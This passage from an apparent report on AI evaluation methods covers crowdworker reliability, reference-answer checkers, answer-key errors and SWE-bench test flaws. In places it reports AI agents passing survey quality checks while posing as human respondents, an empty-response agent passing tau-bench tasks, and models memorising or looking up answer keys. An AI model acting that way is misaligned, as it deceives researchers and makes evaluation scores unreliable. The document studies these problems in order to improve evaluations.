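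The crowdworkers' ratings were too generous by the experts' definition of empathy. But for nine components, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd's ratings matched these better than the experts' ratings did on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. If the aim is to measure whether a person feels heard, the crowd judged better than the experts, though still not very well. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support-seekers might both simply rate generously, which would make their scores match without any shared insight. A correlation coefficient would help to test this because it ignores differences in overall generosity.

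### Can better study design fix unreliable crowds?

Critics of crowdsourcing point out that workers often disagree. Defenders reply that the people running evaluations cause part of the problem by giving poor instructions and collecting only one rating per output.

The retrieval study partly supports this reply. Gienapp and colleagues collected 47,320 judgements from 420 workers, with five workers answering seven questions about each pair of answers. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.19 at first. The researchers then estimated each worker's competence and removed roughly the quarter with the lowest estimates, which raised alpha to 0.41. When they also excluded the fifth of pairs on which workers mostly failed to reach a majority, alpha rose to 0.48.

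Those gains look better than they are. The competence estimates depend on how consistent workers' answers are with one another, so removing low scorers partly just removes disagreement, as does setting aside the pairs on which workers split. A small check with experts is more convincing. Three of the researchers judged 30 of the difficult pairs, and their agreement was barely better than chance (alpha = 0.03). The workers probably disagreed on those pairs because the answers were about equally good.

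Workers also agreed less when they rated single answers on a four-point scale than when they compared pairs. Alpha for single answers was 0.21 even after the competence correction, about half the figure for pairs. The single-answer test covered only 47 answers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that evaluators should use pairs when they only need to know which answer is better.

The empathy study is less encouraging for those who defend using crowdworkers. In one of its datasets, crowdworkers had received up to an hour of training with feedback. In another, several workers rated each conversation and the researchers averaged their scores. Neither group matched the experts. On whether a reply explored the person's experiences, the trained workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.51, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.84.

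The study didn't fully test the defenders' reply, because only one trained worker rated each conversation, and the workers whose scores were averaged had seen examples but had no comparable training. Training may well have helped, since the trained workers agreed with the experts more closely than the study's median of 0.33 on all three of their questions, although those questions also used a simpler scale. Averaging can't correct generous scoring that most workers share, so evaluators need either instructions that explain what counts as dismissive or different judges.

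### Quality control for crowds

The first step is to screen crowdworkers, and a good record on the platform is not enough. Gienapp and colleagues used Prolific, a platform geared towards academic research, and accepted only native English speakers with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%. They still excluded about a quarter of the workers.

Data quality also depends on the platform. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents, found that platforms with their own participant panels provided better data than marketplaces that combine several sources. The panels also cost less per response of acceptable quality. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the lead author works for Prolific, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

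Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, catch workers who aren't reading. Items with known answers test whether workers can do the task. Some of these items should be well written but false, because otherwise a worker who judges only by style could get them all right.

Evaluators also need to pay workers enough to take their time. Snow and colleagues paid about a fifth of a cent per headline. Gienapp and colleagues paid about $13.20 an hour, based on an average of 25 minutes per questionnaire of 15 pairs. They rejected any questionnaire finished in under ten minutes, which is only enough time to read about half of each text quickly. Workers paid a fixed amount per questionnaire earn more per hour if they rush, and a minimum time limits that incentive.

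Preference arenas have less control, because anyone can vote. Chiang and colleagues tested a method that flags users whose votes differ from earlier votes on the same models. It caught 13 of 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. People who set out to manipulate a ranking would presumably be harder to catch.

### Workers who use chatbots

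A crowdworker who pastes the task into a chatbot may submit the model's judgement as their own without the evaluator knowing. If several workers use the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote will remove fewer of them.

The most direct evidence on how often crowdworkers use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they used it on only 1% of submissions, and that rate didn't rise detectably over the period. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

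All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the estimate could be too high for Prolific as a whole. It could also be too low, because the researchers couldn't see activity in other chatbots. About three quarters of the people who shared their histories used other chatbots more than once a month.

Other estimates are much higher, especially for writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used chatbots to produce text. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed chatbot use. Judges mostly give ratings and choices, where a chatbot saves less effort. But Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions included such answers, which Prolific's chatbot detector doesn't screen. Researchers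 approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, which helps explain why a high approval rate is weak evidence of honest work.

Crowdworkers' use of chatbots appears to vary greatly by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on two platforms in summer 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using chatbots, based on copying and pasting and on what participants admitted. Requiring a minimum completion time would not have screened out the suspected users, who tended to take longer than the others. Comprehension checks did somewhat better, as 67% of suspected users passed, compared with 91% of everyone else. Chatbots can easily answer such questions, so the suspected users who failed may have used one for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

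Xu and Malkin also tried two ways to reduce chatbot use. On Prolific, they asked a separate group of 50 not to use AI and found no suspected cases, but the original group had only four, so the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Suspected chatbot use was lower, at 27.5% or more, but 29% of responses were of very poor quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. An evaluator would do better to choose another platform than to try to prevent chatbot use on Mechanical Turk.

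Software agents that complete whole tasks without a person are a separate problem, and estimates of how common they are conflict. The study of 5,200 respondents detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The studies used different tests, and some of those who failed may have been inattentive humans. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, so ordinary attention checks won't show how common agents are.

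A few workers account for most of the known chatbot use, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies. In their data, removing the top 5% of workers would have cut the rate from 1% to 0.4%, although an evaluator would first have to identify them. The evaluator could look for them by including outputs that popular chatbots are known to misjudge and checking which workers keep making the same mistakes.

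## The case for comparing outputs with reference answers

Reference answers help AI evaluators score consistently, just as two teachers who mark the same arithmetic test with the same answer key will give the same marks. People write the answers once, and a program can then score each new model in seconds for almost nothing, while GDPval's expert graders would need thousands of hours per model.

The scores are also repeatable, because a program that compares two short texts always returns the same result. Users' standards, by contrast, rise over time, and a model judge can change its score between runs. Anyone with the answer key can also check it for errors, publish corrections and rescore every model from its saved outputs. Executable tests, which store the expected result of running a program, share most of these advantages.

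### Ways to compare an output with a reference

Suppose a visitor asks whether a museum is open every day, and the reference answer is "The museum is closed on Mondays". One model correctly replies "It shuts on Mondays", while another wrongly replies "The museum is open on Mondays".

Exact match accepts an output only if its text is identical to the reference, so it rejects both replies. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

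Answer extraction is more flexible. A program finds the final answer in the output and applies rules to recognise equivalent forms. In the mathematics checker described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the program takes the answer that follows the model's reasoning, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. If the two differ, a library called Math-Verify checks whether they are equivalent. Such rules can match "0.5" with "1/2", but "It shuts on Mondays" still fails unless someone has written a rule for it.

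Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a model from scoring well with one or two words that are likely to match. If the output is shorter than the reference, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output; otherwise it is 1.

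Neither museum reply shares a four-word run with the reference, so both would score zero on the full formula. Evaluators usually avoid this problem by calculating BLEU over a whole test set. For these short sentences, it is easier to stop at two-word runs and take the square root of p₁ × p₂:

| Reply | p₁ | p₂ | BP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It shuts on Mondays" (right) | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
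| "The museum is open on Mondays" (wrong) | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1 | 0.71 |

The wrong reply scores almost three times as high, because it differs from the reference by only one word.

Learned similarity metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words, so they could score "shuts" as close to "closed". But "open" and "closed" also appear in similar contexts, so their representations may be close too. Other learned metrics are trained on people's ratings of text quality. Gehrmann and colleagues point to studies in which simple, deliberately misleading examples caused even the newer metrics to fail.

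The most flexible method is to give a model the question, the reference and the output, and ask only whether the output matches the reference. A competent model should accept "It shuts on Mondays" and reject the other reply. This is easier than judging the output without a reference, because the reference supplies the museum's opening hours.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on maths answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected over 40% of correct answers. The correctness labels came from GPT-4o and seem sound, since they agreed closely with human judgements (kappa of 0.93).

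False rejects were more common with stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more complicated forms. A rule-based checker may therefore understate how much a new model has improved.

*TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongly rejected answers to differences in language, formatting and notation. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The reference answer was √6P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the benchmark's scorer gave the model no credit.

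Scores also depend on the checker's settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit of four configurations of widely used maths checkers. Given the same set of rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals, the strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. To make a score reproducible, evaluators therefore need to publish the checker's version and settings along with the answer key.

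Some published figures look much worse because they measure the share of rejected answers that were correct, whereas the 14% above is the share of correct answers that the checkers rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite a set of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. This kind of figure matters most to developers who study failures to decide what to fix, because they would waste a lot of effort if they took every rejection at face value. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a model judge considered 28% to 48% of supposed errors acceptable on ST-VQA, a set of questions about images.

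Rule-based checkers also transfer poorly to new subjects. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers from a range of subjects, all judged correct by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of them, while a model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. Gemini's mistakes may account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

But replacing rules with a model can lead to wrong answers being accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of maths problems, a model checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers and a rule-based checker passed none. A good compromise is to apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a model. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

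### How often the references are wrong

Even a perfect checker gives the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of very difficult academic questions. A 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which Ansari and colleagues cite, concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

The exam's physics questions appear to be no better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 98 of the 202 questions, and Ansari and colleagues had physicists review those 98. The model was at fault in only eight cases. Another 86 had a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete question, so at least 43% of the 202 questions were flawed. The physicists saw the model's answers, so a persuasive mistake could have influenced some of their decisions.

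After the researchers removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, while the number of correct answers fell only from about 96 to about 91. Removing questions that a model failed always raises its score, but it doesn't show that the model could have answered sound versions of them.

The results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed-matter theory, are more convincing. The physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method.

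Errors in reference answers can have a much smaller effect on other benchmarks. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answers to 612 multiple-choice medical questions and flagged those it judged wrong. A second reviewer was told to defend the published answer, and a flag stood only if that reviewer also rejected the answer. Removing the 125 questions whose flags stood raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and barely changed their order. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) notes that correcting the references did change the ranking on a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries.

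Error rates also depend on what auditors count as an error. Among the medical questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 flags stood, of which only four were for a plainly wrong reference answer and 39 were for ambiguous wording. A model can still lose marks unfairly on any of the 60.

Other audits have produced very different rates:

- In MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, experts had marked 9 of 373 questions as flawed in a sample used by *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026). That sample is too small to give a reliable rate for the whole test.
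- An automated audit flagged 26.6% of 1,047 answers to medical calculations as likely errors, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025).
- Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked 40 maths and reasoning references that GPT-4 had written for the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. They found 15 that were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

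Errors in reference answers can also spread, because developers rarely revisit the answers after release and later benchmarks copy them, as Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

### Giving a model judge the reference

There is good evidence that a correct reference helps a model judge, at least for questions with one right answer. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, which took about an hour per question, and grade models' answers. They added the corrected MT-Bench questions and compared model judges with the human graders. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the graders rose from a kappa of 0.46 without a reference to 0.69 with a human-written one. A small model with a human-written reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

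References helped most on questions the judge couldn't answer itself. Having the judge write its own reference doesn't solve this problem. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own solution, its kappa was only 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) explains that a judge in this position treats its own mistake as the standard and penalises correct answers.

These were older models, but newer ones also seem to need the reference answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had models including Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to twelve open-ended exam questions. Removing the marking criteria but keeping the official answer left reliability almost unchanged (an intraclass correlation of 0.888, compared with 0.880). Removing the official answer as well reduced it to 0.628 and made the models grade more generously. The study had no human graders,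 so it shows that the official answer made the models more consistent, but not how often they were right.

Judges also need instructions on how to use the reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models which of two responses people preferred, giving them references mostly written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Adding a reference to an existing prompt raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0%. A new prompt that explained how to compare the responses with the reference reached 79.1%. The new prompt also improved other instructions, but a similar prompt without a reference reached only 73.7%, so most of the gain probably came from using the reference well.

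A wrong reference answer can be worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues changed the human-written solutions so that they reached wrong answers, agreement with the human graders fell to 0.21, less than half what it was without a reference.

Some AI judges ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

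GPT-5's behaviour of following the reference answer is better for reproducibility, but it repeats every mistake in the answer key. A judge that overrides the key may correct some mistakes, but then nobody knows whether a score reflects the key or the judge's own view. Evaluators could instead ask the judge for a verdict that follows the key and a separate warning if the key looks wrong. People could then review the warnings and correct the key for every model at once.

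### Maintaining an answer key

The best protection against wrong references is independent double-keying. Two qualified people answer each question without seeing the proposed answer or each other's work, and a third examines any differences. If each makes a mistake on 5% of questions and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25%, often in different ways. Ambiguous wording can still mislead both, so they should write down any assumptions they make.

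Mathematical answers allow a stricter check. *RePro* (2026) keeps a question only if Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, can confirm a proof of its answer. Gupta and Joshi caution that Lean checks the formal version of a problem, which may differ in meaning from the original question.

Evaluators also need a list of acceptable variants, such as "180 minutes" for "three hours". They can extend the list by reading a sample of rejected answers from several models. They should then rescore every model's saved outputs with the extended list, because otherwise the models whose answers they read will have an advantage.

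Few teams can recheck every old question, but they can use models' results to choose which ones to check. A question is suspicious if strong models miss it and weaker ones get it right. Land used a statistical method based on patterns in 114 models' results, and 95% of the 200 items it ranked most suspicious had wrong labels. A question is also suspicious if many models give the same supposedly wrong answer. The medical audit flagged 94 questions that all twelve models had missed and on which at least eight had given the same answer, and the flag was upheld for 59 of them.

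Auditing only the questions that models miss introduces its own bias. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it gets undeserved credit and nobody checks the question. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric model, acknowledges this gap in its own audit, which covered only questions that at least one strong model had missed. Including a random sample of questions that every model passed would help. When evaluators retire a flawed question, they should also rescore earlier models without it, or old and new results won't be comparable.

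Finally, a model may have seen a public answer key in its training data, or may find it online during the test if it has web access. *JFinBench* (2026) takes new questions from recent Japanese financial exams and gives zero to any attempt in which the model was exposed to the answer key. Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. A large drop on the newer questions suggests memorisation, although those questions may be harder. A model that repeats an unusual wrong answer from the key has probably seen the key.

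Keeping the answers private reduces leaks but makes mistakes harder to find. Ansari and colleagues couldn't obtain the official answers to CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, so their auditors had to work out their own. Benchmark owners who keep answers private should at least let independent experts inspect them.

### When many different answers are good

A reference is a much weaker guide when a task has many good answers. Gienapp and colleagues tested this with six written answers to each search topic. They used the crowdworkers' top-ranked answer as the reference, then ranked the other five with BLEU, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, another overlap metric. Across seven aspects of quality, the correlation with the crowd's ranking never exceeded 0.34. Even when only the best and worst answers were compared, it reached 0.48 at most.

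More references would cover more of the possible answers, but in the same study a human-written answer cost $2.89, compared with about six cents for a single crowd judgement. Reusing a reference for a hundred systems would cut its cost to about three cents per output, but that is poor value if similarity to the reference is a weak indicator of quality.

Even a capable model judge can wrongly flag more correct text when it is given a reference. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a model to find errors in news summaries. With the original article, the model wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. When they added a good human-written summary as a reference, it wrongly flagged 70%. They suggest that the judge treated true statements as unsupported because the reference left them out. The experiment used one judge and one dataset, but repeated runs gave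 similar results.

In the same study, providing a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers accepted. Evaluators could get some of this benefit for summaries by storing a short list of facts that any good summary must include. They would still need another judge to decide whether the rest of the summary is accurate, well chosen and clear.

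## The case for running the output

Most programming tasks have many good answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 177 correct software fixes. The code in 45 of them differed from the developers' own fix, and some of those changed a different part of the program. Running a program shows what it does, regardless of how the code is written.

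The main argument for judging outputs by running them is that style has no influence on the verdict. A function that returns the wrong number fails the test, however confidently the model explains it. Tests are also as cheap and consistent as reference answers, and a developer can see from a failed test which input caused the failure, which is more useful than a low mark.

### Unit tests and pass@k

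Suppose someone asks a model for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A unit test calls the function with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. An evaluator might test 2023, which was not a leap year, and 2024, which was. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 would pass both tests but wrongly count 1900 as a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Adding 1900 as a third test would catch the mistake.

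Models give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators often collect several and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes. They generate n answers, count the c answers that pass, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose 3 of 10 answers pass and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and C(7, 5) = 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures. The chance of picking only failures is 21/252, or 0.083, so pass@5, the chance that at least one of the five passes, is 0.917.

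Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, the formula above gives the correct value. Calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 from the 30% pass rate is simpler, but that method gives results that are too low on average.

The same ten answers give a pass@1 of 0.3 and a pass@5 of 0.917. Pass@5 is appropriate if the user has tests that can pick out the answer that works. For someone who takes the first answer, the relevant figure is pass@1. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) consider pass@1 closer to the experience of using a coding tool.

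### SWE-bench's two sets of tests

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's description of a problem, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests for judging the patch. The first set fails on the original code and must pass after the patch, which shows that the problem is gone. The second set passes on the original code and must still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else those tests cover. If the task were to repair the faulty leap-year function, the test for 1900 would belong in the first set and the test for 2024 in the second. The model has no access to either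 set and gets credit only if every test passes.

The original SWE-bench contained many unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one that required an exact warning message, which the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. These 500 tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability, and much of the research on how well tests evaluate code uses them.

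### Checking what an agent changed

When an AI agent books a flight or edits a file, an evaluator can compare the final state of the database or computer with the expected state, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for such evaluations. A good state check accepts every final state that counts as success. It also covers things the agent should have left alone, because an agent that books the right flight but cancels another has failed the task. The expected state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it.

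An agent can pass some of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents, by doing nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these, so it outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35% of the airline tasks.

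State checks can also mark good work as failed. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, relied on live websites. Some of them changed after its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes.

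### Proof checkers

Tests check a limited number of inputs, while a mathematical proof covers every case. To use a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Lean's verdict is about as trustworthy as any judge's can be, however long the proof is. This matters now that AI models write proofs few people could check by hand.

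But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, and Gupta and Joshi caution that this statement may not mean what its author intended. If someone wrongly defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, Lean will accept a valid proof that a faulty leap-year function fits this definition. Lean's conventions can cause less obvious mistakes. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, so a formula with subtraction can mean something different than it does in a textbook.

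Someone who knows the mathematics therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original. They also have to check that the proof adds no axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps, which Lean allows with a warning. They don't have to read the proof itself, which is usually much longer than the statement.

### Wrong patches that pass

Ordinary test suites leave many cases unchecked, so some wrong patches pass. SWE-bench makes this more likely by running only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of the projects' tests on 877 passing patches from three AI tools and found that 68 of them (7.8%) were wrong. Removing these patches lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

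Wang and colleagues then had a model write new tests to distinguish an AI tool's patch from the developers' fix, and found a difference in results for 29.6% of the patches. In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates, but only when a certain setting was off. The AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the program accepted coordinates that were imaginary.

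A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, since the issue may not specify what the program should do with a particular input. The researchers examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. Of the 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data in x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had missing values, so a patch that produced an error when only x had missing values could still pass. The 15.7% comes only from tasks with insufficient tests, so it is a poor estimate of the rate for the whole benchmark.

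*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, found far more failures. The researchers first added tests for code that the existing tests never reached. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch the ones that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place. UTBoost's extra tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

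The *SWE-ABS* paper calls all the rejected patches incorrect, which is probably too strong. One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches failed the new test because they couldn't handle a password stored as a number. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so whether these patches are wrong depends on what a careful developer should have anticipated.

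The researchers checked all 500 tasks for this problem, found 53 with new tests that were too closely tied to the developers' fix, and corrected those tests. If they had left out those 53 tasks instead, the stronger tests would have rejected 15.2% of the patches, still about twice the share that failed when Wang and colleagues ran the developers' full test suites.

Other benchmarks have similar gaps. KernelBench asks models to write fast code for graphics chips and tests it on random arrays of numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that the tests never varied the shape of the arrays, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

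Tests of correctness also don't measure speed. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues re-ran 30 fixes that AI agents had written to make software faster and that projects had accepted. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. To judge speed, evaluators have to time the program repeatedly under controlled conditions. Correctness tests don't measure readability either. Maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, partly because the code is hard to read, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

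### Correct patches that fail

A test can also require something that the task description doesn't mention, as in the Terminal-Bench example of a working script saved somewhere the tests don't check. In SWE-bench Verified, one task is to make the diagrams from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show the data types that programmers noted in their code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the developers created for their own fix, but the task description never mentions that name. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests stop with an error before they check anything.

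In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details, as in the pylint example. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in the mathematics library sympy, but the tests also covered two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.

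Tests like these can reward memory more than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a new option called "edit_only", which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks.

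OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within months. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, which leads to accepting incorrect patches rather than rejecting correct ones.

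Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro have also found both kinds of error. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* used Claude to check 100 random tasks and reports that lenient tests were the most common problem. It also describes a test that wrongly requires the program to return "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit of 30 random tasks in which an AI judge independently assessed the patches. Going by the judge's verdicts, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve, which ran the audit, makes a competing benchmark, so its figures need independent confirmation.

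### How many tasks have unfair tests?

The 59.4% figure covers only 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A group chosen this way will naturally contain many flawed tasks. The audit found about 82, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, though o3 could solve those consistently.

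Two other studies suggest lower rates. Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid and extrapolated from this that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks are invalid. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

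In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two AI models the description and tests for every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They flagged a task only if both models thought that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. This flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, the method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Those were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

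| Source | Tasks examined in SWE-bench Verified | Flawed tasks found | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Issues with patches that failed the tests | 1 of 27 (3.7%) | no estimate |
| Brand and Denain | Tasks that five leading systems all failed | 14 of 40 (35%) | 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI | Tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently | about 82 of 138 (59.4%) | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All tasks | 117 of 500 | 23% |

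Extrapolation explains little of the gap between Epoch AI's and OpenAI's findings. If Brand and Denain's rate of 35% applied to OpenAI's 138 tasks, about 48 would be flawed, or 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers found flaws more often in similarly difficult tasks, perhaps because at least six engineers looked at each task and any of them could flag a problem for a second team to check.

METR measured something different. An overly strict test matters only when a model writes a correct patch that lacks the unstated detail. METR also counted a patch as valid only if a maintainer would accept it, so a patch that worked but was untidy didn't count. With only 27 issues, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 18%.

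Probably 15% to 25% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that could fail a correct patch. The effect on scores is harder to estimate. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests, then re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. But looser tests let more patches through even if the originals were fair. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. They therefore treat the gain from loosening the strict tests, 33 to 60 tasks per system, as an upper limit.

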